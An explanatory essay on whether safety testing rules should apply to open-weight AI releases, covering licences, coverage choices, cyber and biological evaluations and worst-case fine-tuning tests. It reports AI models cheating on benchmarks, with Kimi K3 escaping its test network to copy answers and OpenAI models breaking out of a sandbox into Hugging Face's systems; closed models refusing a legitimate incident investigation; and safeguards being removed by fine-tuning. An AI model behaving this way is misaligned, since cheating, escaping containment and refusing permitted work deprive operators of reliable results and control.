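# Whether safety testing rules should apply to open-weight model releases

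## What is an open-weight release, and what does a testing rule consist of?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, often more than a trillion, that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States all published the weights of large models in 2026. Anthropic keeps its models' weights on computers it controls, as OpenAI and Google do with their strongest models, and customers can use these closed models only through a service. Governments that want developers to test powerful models before release have to decide whether the requirement should cover open-weight models.

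### Weights, code and data

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It combines those lists with its weights through a series of layers, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Before training, the weights are close to random and the predictions are useless. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over trillions of tokens, until the predictions are good. The final weights contain all of the model's abilities and any tendency to refuse dangerous requests that the developer has trained into it.

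An open-weight release is a set of files containing the model's weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, another word for weights), and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model takes a server full of expensive chips.

People often call such models "open source", but the label usually overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this practical, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially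 equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that the law forbids sharing, such as medical records, but must describe them in detail. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested existing models against the definition passed Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, which lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

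DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model with an open-source licence, but according to its documentation, it is not open-source AI in the Initiative's sense. DeepSeek (2026) releases the weights and code under an open-source licence but describes the training data only as public information from the internet and datasets from outside providers. It lists neither, so nobody could rebuild the model from this description.

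The missing data and code matter less for safety rules than the weights do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that someone who wants to repurpose a model needs only the weights. An evaluator might still want the data, to check whether the developer had filtered out dangerous material. The open-source label doesn't assure safety either, because the Initiative treats responsible development as a separate topic and sets no conditions on it.

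### What the licences permit

A licence sets the terms on which a developer releases weights. DeepSeek V4 comes under the MIT licence, a short text that software developers have used for decades. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* allows anyone who obtains a copy to "deal in the Software without restriction", including by modifying and selling it. The only condition is that every copy must include the copyright and permission notices. The licence also disclaims all warranty and liability.

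Kimi K3's licence begins with nearly the same grant, then adds conditions for large companies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* defines a "Model as a Service" business as one that gives third parties access to the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company that runs such a business "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use if its revenue and that of its affiliates together exceed $20 million over any twelve months. Because all of the group's revenue counts, every large cloud company already exceeds the threshold. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

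Custom terms of this sort come and go. Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026) traces the spread of the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences among Chinese developers in 2025 to DeepSeek, which dropped its custom licence when it released R1. In 2026 several of the largest models have custom licences again. Mistral Large 4 is free to use unless the user sells hosting of the model, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), and Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, the model it released in December.

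The stricter licences are not safety measures. Moonshot AI's conditions protect its income from hosting. Its licence addresses misuse only by requiring users to comply with applicable law, and a small criminal group running the model privately would owe Moonshot AI nothing and need no agreement with it. Some developers do forbid particular uses, but the effect is doubtful. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position on the question.

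### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to shut off two of its most advanced models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal). The shutdown could work because customers used the models through a service and had no copy of the weights. By contrast, Kimi K3 has been downloaded 2.78 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and DeepSeek V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, 4.65 million times, according to Forkast. These figures overstate how many people have a copy, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but one surviving copy is enough to make more. Widely used open-source licences also give durable permission, which the original developer generally cannot take back from people who have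 already downloaded the software (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*).

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also cannot see how people use the copies they download. DeepSeek, for example, offers V4 both through its own service and as downloadable weights. People who use the service must accept its terms, and DeepSeek can inspect their requests and close their accounts. People who download the weights deal with DeepSeek once, at most. Few people own hardware that can run a model of this size, so many use a host, meaning a website or cloud service that stores or runs copies, and a host can monitor its own customers. But the host is a different company, perhaps in a different country, and a determined user can avoid it by renting or buying machines.

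The third change is that anyone can alter the model. Amazon (2026) advertises that customers can run Ergo on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. The usual method is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by continuing its training on new examples. Whoever does this can then publish the resulting derivative model. Other changes are more routine, such as Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-GGUF*, a third-party conversion of the August version of V4 into a file format for local use. Fine-tuning can teach a model a company's product catalogue, but it can also teach the model to stop refusing requests. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for another purpose, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

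Until the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, it has the same control as the developer of a closed one. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its own service on 6 October, planned roughly three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before release, and published the weights on 29 October. Mistral chose to do this, but a testing rule would make some version of it compulsory, or at least expected.

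### The four parts of a testing rule

A testing rule has to settle whom it covers, what the tests measure, who judges the results and what happens if a model fails. Two people who both favour "mandatory testing" can disagree on all four.

A rule's coverage is the set of models and developers it applies to. Most proposals start with a threshold of measured capability or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), so that a university's small model is not covered. Open-weight models also raise the question of who carries the duty, because the original developer, the maker of a derivative model and the host often don't know each other. Slater argues that each party's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. He thinks too many bills assume that a single company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens downstream.

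The debate over what to measure has largely converged on three dangers. In a cyber test, evaluators give the model real or realistic software and record whether it can find and exploit a flaw. Biological tests measure how much the model would help someone make or spread a pathogen, for instance by having it troubleshoot laboratory procedures. In tests for loss of control, evaluators let the model work as an agent in a simulated setting and watch whether it deceives its overseers, evades monitoring or goes beyond its task. A rule need not cover all three. According to Ramkumar, the voluntary review framework that the US government showed to AI companies in August 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities alone.

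Someone has to decide which test scores make a model too dangerous to release. This can be the developer, an independent evaluator or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government. When developers decide for themselves, the standard varies by company, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Letting a government decide does not by itself make the standard clear. Ramkumar's sources warned that companies and the White House could disagree about which capabilities are "state-of-the-art" and therefore bring a model under the American framework.

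The consequences of failing a test range from a line in a published report to a ban on release. Open-weight and closed models differ most in how their developers can respond to a failure. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add filters, release it to selected customers, or release it and tighten the safeguards later. Downloaded weights do not include the filters on a company's servers, and later corrections reach only the people who choose to download them. The developer of an open-weight model that fails can retrain it, offer it only as a service, or withhold it. If the rule requires only disclosure, the developer can also publish the failing model along with its test results.

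Commentators tend to use "licensing" for rules that require government approval before a model is released, which gives the word two meanings in this debate. It can mean the state's permission for a developer to release a model, or the developer's grant to users, which takes effect once they have the weights. The two are unconnected, so a government could refuse approval to a model that its developer meant to release under the MIT licence, and could approve one whose licence forbids nearly everything. Below, "licence-based" coverage always refers to the developer's release terms, including whether the weights are public.

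### Two separate choices about coverage

A rule can depend on the country that a model or its developer comes from, on whether the weights are public and under what licence, on both, or on neither. There is at least one real rule or proposal of each kind, though not all of them are testing rules.

| | Licence-based | Licence-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin-based** | A ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which US officials were reportedly considering in July 2026 | The No Adversarial AI Act, a US bill against federal agencies' use of AI from China and other "foreign adversaries" |
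| **Origin-neutral** | The exemption for open-weight models, American and Chinese, in the US review framework of August 2026 | Anthropic's call for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |

Anthropic, which sells closed models, responded to the reported ban in a July 2026 statement. It opposes any such ban and asks instead for models to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, wherever they come from. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both US parties introduced in 2025, applies according to the developer's country, whether a model is open-weight or closed.

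The bottom-left entry needs a qualification. Ramkumar describes an exemption for open-weight models from US companies, and 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Bloomberg report, says it also covers Chinese models. The exemption therefore doesn't depend on a model's origin. The framework as a whole may, since the only closed models Ramkumar mentions it covering are American.

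A rule that bases coverage on licences can single out open-weight models, as the ban would, or leave them out, as the framework does. Coverage can also depend on the licence's exact terms. Slater describes a California bill on age checks that exempts distributors of operating systems if their licence lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" the software. If a testing rule used that wording, DeepSeek V4 would clearly be exempt. Kimi K3's status would be open to legal dispute, because its licence grants those rights to everyone but requires large hosts to negotiate before using them commercially.

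The two choices are independent, so a politician who promises to treat all countries alike has not said whether open-weight models would need testing. Suppose that four models are equally capable: Anthropic's Claude, which is American and closed; Amazon's Ergo, which is American and open-weight; Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which is Chinese and open-weight; and a closed Chinese model. Anthropic's proposal would cover all four. An origin-neutral rule that exempted open-weight models would cover only Claude and the closed Chinese model. A rule for all Chinese models would cover Kimi K3 and the closed Chinese model, while a rule for Chinese open-weight models would cover only Kimi K3. Mistral's Large 4, which is open-weight and neither American nor Chinese, would need testing only under Anthropic's proposal.

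## Do open-weight models add risks that would justify testing them?

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Releasing a dangerous model adds almost no risk if criminals can already get the same help from another model, a textbook or a hired expert. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president, used this standard in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended that the government keep monitoring them. The models it considered are long out of date, but developers still use the standard. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes testing a coding model for catastrophic risks and misaligned behaviour. Meta concluded that the model added no such risks "beyond those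 present in the current AI ecosystem" and published the weights for that reason.

How much risk an open-weight model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose that open-weight models improve a little every month and each developer compares its model with the previous one. No single release adds much risk, yet after a year anyone can download something far more dangerous than before. The best closed models may be better at hacking than any model available for download, but they are of little use to a criminal whose requests the developer blocks. The sensible comparison is therefore with the help an attacker could actually get, including from closed models with their safeguards on.

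Testing also needs less justification than a ban. A government should have to show that a release would probably do serious harm before stopping it, but good reason to suspect that it might is enough to require a test. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models also apply to open-weight ones. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cyber test, a contractor's misconfiguration let the model onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously because its weights would be public.

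### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking a cipher. It also tested them on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had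 broadly held.

CAISI, the US counterpart, compares models using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can put models on a common scale even if they were tested on partly different tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one should succeed about 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used this method on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that was probably the most capable open-weight model available when it came out in June.

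| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model at a similar level | Gap between releases | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, several benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | AISI |
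| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | New cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months | AISI |

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in general ability than in cyber ability. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek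 V4 Pro.

A gap in months can be misleading because progress is uneven. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open-weight model four months behind such a jump may lack an entire skill.

### What the official cyber tests found

To show that a release adds cyber risk, evaluators need evidence that the model can carry out attacks, that it will do so when asked, and that attackers would achieve more with it than with what they already have. Official tests now provide quite good evidence on the first two points.

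CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model became available as a service and four days before its weights became available. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* takes this as proof that reviews of Chinese open-weight models are feasible. But the evaluation covered only cyber capabilities, and the evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

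One of these was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash up to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap was widest at the top milestone, which the most capable models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 reached for none.

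The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. However, nobody defends the simulated network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

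CAISI's comparison, which led to headlines about Kimi K3 lagging its rivals, is less reassuring about marginal risk. CAISI tested the US closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The better baseline for an attacker is therefore GLM-5.2, the strongest model anyone could already download, and Kimi K3 beat it on both tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also ran its own copy of Kimi K3. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives a stronger impression of the model than those headlines and found it particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

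Tests of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed much of the remaining doubt about capability. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports how AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. On a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, though two newer OpenAI models have. It is fair to call the two models comparable, but there were too few attempts to call Kimi K3.1 Pro better. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. Each of its successful attacks cost about $42.

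The US government's June order used export controls to keep foreign nationals away from Mythos and led Anthropic to shut off two models. Five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests. That adds substantially to what an unsophisticated attacker can get, even though AISI cautions that the ranges still had no active defenders and don't show that a model could break into a well-defended network. There is much less evidence on the third point, what attackers do with such models in practice. Laboratory tests can't provide it, so investigators would have to trace real intrusions to particular models, which is hard when the attacker runs the model privately.

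### Kimi K3 leaves its test environment

Loss of control is a different kind of risk, in which the model itself does something its operators didn't intend. In August researchers at Frontier Security, a US start-up, reported that Kimi K3 had left the environment where they were testing its cyber skills. It probed the network, found it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the answers.

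Early coverage exaggerated the incident. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the model as breaking out of a British government sandbox (a test environment meant to be sealed off from everything else). AISI's only role was writing Inspect, the free software Frontier Security used to build its test. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) reports that the network settings allowed some outgoing traffic, including to GitHub. AISI called Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Frontier Security said it had not meant to allow internet access.

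Kimi K3 cheated by copying an answer sheet from a public website. An agent that treats a restriction as one more obstacle is a real problem for anyone who deploys it. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model", but this incident is poor evidence of that. The CAISI and AISI tests are much better evidence.

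Closed models have done worse. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts how, in July, OpenAI models that were also trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped their sandbox, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. These incidents are not evidence that open-weight models are more prone to such behaviour. The difference is that Moonshot AI can't recall copies of Kimi K3, and some of the people running them will configure their networks as carelessly as a professional testing company did.

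Good evidence of a marginal risk here would show that a model acts against its operators outside contrived tests, and that it could keep itself running if they tried to stop it. The published evidence falls well short of this. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited Kimi K3 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour was several times higher in one configuration than in another. Kimi K3 also almost always showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. If this finding holds up, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, for both open-weight and closed models.

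### Hugging Face turns to GLM-5.2

The same break-in became the best-known argument for open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone there knew whose models were responsible, describes how the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

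Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct what had happened by sending the log to leading closed models through their developers' services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies those models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company's systems.

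This is evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender when closed ones don't. But it is only one case, and the closed models failed because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Their developers could fix that by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, although those teams would still have to send their secrets to another company. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident.

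The episode also shows why it is hard to grade a cyber test as pass or fail. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop exploits when it was working as an agent. An evaluator would record that as a weakness, but the model was useful to Hugging Face largely because it would handle attack material.

### Does broad access help defenders or attackers?

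A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of technology companies made the general case for broad access in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, as well as OpenAI and Google. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. It also argues that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws, that closed models can be breached too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

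Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that broad access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. He worries most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. Both sides have money at stake, since many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or open-weight models and Anthropic sells closed ones.

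In cybersecurity the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter, but AISI treats the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same abilities. Giving everyone access at once would end that head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, so the head start is already short. It also does little for organisations that have no access to the closed models or are slow to install updates. In ExploitBench, which gives models the patch along with the flaw, the best closed models could turn about half of the patches into complete attacks. Once an open-weight model can do the same, every published fix will help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it.

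The letter is weakest on biology, because its argument about defenders covers cybersecurity but not pathogens. A company can install a software update overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, and an AI model speeds up only some of that. I expect the asymmetry Amodei describes is real, although he presents it as a worry, not a finding. He wants testing before release to settle the matter. Testing could settle only part of it, because a test can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how fast a health service would respond.

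### Putting a number on biological risk

There is little direct evidence about open-weight models and biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often and in more detail than US models did, but its benchmark didn't check whether the answers were correct. MacCarthy cites a researcher who asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model would answer such a question, but to establish marginal risk, evaluators would need to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet and existing models, preferably on real but harmless laboratory work.

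In 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Soon afterward, a researcher concerned mainly with loss of control tried to estimate the harm if models that really had this ability were open-weight. He estimated about 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if only well-guarded closed models had it.

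Most of that figure comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. He took Covid-19 to have killed about 30 million people and guessed that open release would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than Covid-19. The result depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic, which nobody knows. He called the estimate quite uncertain, and it wouldn't be surprising if it were ten times too high or too low.

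At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model as a service, could match that. Even so, he thought such a release would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study and retrain a capable model, which helps them work on keeping AI under control. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

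His conclusion depends almost entirely on those beliefs. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open release would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000. Almost any reduction would be enough to offset those deaths, but almost any increase would make the release much worse than the biological risk alone suggests. He acknowledged that open weights could increase the toll, because they may also help outsiders make AI more powerful. A reader who thinks takeover unlikely, or who isn't sure whether open weights make it more or less likely, has no clear benefit to weigh against the 100,000 deaths.

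He didn't advocate such releases, and said the balance would shift against them if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He also expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help. But better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk at the level of ability he was considering. Open-weight models may already have reached that level, since GLM-5.2 matches the general ability of a closed model released seven months after Claude Opus 4. Neither CAISI's nor AISI's published tests of open-weight models measured this. Although he favoured release on balance, he thought it would be unacceptable for companies not to evaluate their models properly for biological risk.

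## Can a test before release say anything about a model that anyone can modify?

A pre-release test measures one set of weights, and people who download those weights can change them. Critics conclude that testing open-weight models achieves little. An evaluator can confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests, but someone else can train the refusals away within days of release. A government that still relies on the outdated test result then has false assurance.

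### How easily safeguards come off

The technical evidence for this objection is strong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the safeguards that developers train into models, including "unlearning", which tries to erase a dangerous subject from a finished model. Attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. The best defences have lasted several hundred steps when someone other than their inventors attacked them. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

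Most users don't have to do this work themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai make a similar point in guidance for open-weight developers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort potential attackers into four levels of skill and resources. They note that one professional team can publish an unsafe derivative model that people with no skill at all can then run. (Who should answer for derivative models is a separate question.)

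A badly designed test could even make matters worse. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one refuses every malicious request and the other refuses none. Only the first would pass a test of refusals, although a week after release there might be no practical difference between them. Developers would learn to add whatever superficial safeguards the test rewards, as Casper and colleagues warn.

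### Testing the model after an attack

The main reply is that the evaluator should first modify the model as a capable attacker would, and then test the result. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers do this to assess the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, and they consider such worst-case tests necessary before an open release.

Training a model to refuse requests leaves its underlying abilities in place, so a little more training removes the refusals. Those abilities come from the developer's enormous original training run, and an attacker with a modest budget can expose them much more easily than add to them. If that is right, a measurement of the model's abilities without its safeguards should stay roughly accurate long after the refusals have gone.

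But the difference is not absolute. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that a model with little ability in a forbidden subject at release can still acquire it quickly through further training. An evaluator therefore has to train the model in the dangerous subject as well as remove its refusals. Even then, the score shows only what the evaluator got out of the model, and a later attacker may have better data, tools or methods.

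Evaluators also have to attack competently. Casper and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on the settings an attacker chooses, and trying every combination is impractical. *TamperBench* (2026) makes the work more systematic by applying nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models and searching for good settings for each pairing of attack and model, so that a clumsy attack is less likely to make a model look safe.

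### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI published the best-documented worst-case test in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to attack gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models released. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

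They began by training the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived. Next they tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields:

- In biology, they trained it to search the web while solving problems and gave it specialist material. Some of this targeted the debugging of laboratory protocols, where early experiments had shown the model furthest behind human experts.
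- In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles from competitions. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the company's threshold and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers compared the modified model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its threshold for serious concern. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests.

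Without the modification, an evaluator would have recorded the safest possible score on one biology benchmark, which requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

On OpenAI's other biology benchmarks, the modified model beat o3 on one by a single point and scored lower on the rest. It remained worse than experts at debugging protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

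The cyber training achieved very little. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, even before the training. Its score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon on promising approaches, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

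OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the company's own training methods had not brought it to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI published the weights.

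The cyber result is convincing for its time, because a determined and well-funded effort produced almost no improvement. The biology result is less convincing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also didn't try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

They didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models either, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which is an error on the side of caution. The error doesn't affect whether gpt-oss had reached High, because that doesn't depend on the rivals.

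Petropoulos and colleagues object instead that OpenAI applied its own framework to its own model, without outside oversight, and measured the model against a standard that kept changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

### A baseline that every release can raise

The moving target is the most serious weakness in OpenAI's second question, because small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, as well as each new model.

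The baseline also includes models that nobody has tested in this way. When a careless developer publishes a dangerous model, the next developer's model looks safer by comparison, no matter how carefully that developer tests it. Two companies that take turns releasing models could each justify a new one by pointing to the other's most recent release.

Less than a year after the gpt-oss tests, the baseline had risen considerably. None of the models in OpenAI's comparison could complete a simulated network attack without hints, but Kimi K3 completed a 32-step one in CAISI's evaluation. The two evaluations used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who compared a new model only with Kimi K3 would accept as normal an ability that no open-weight model in OpenAI's tests had shown.

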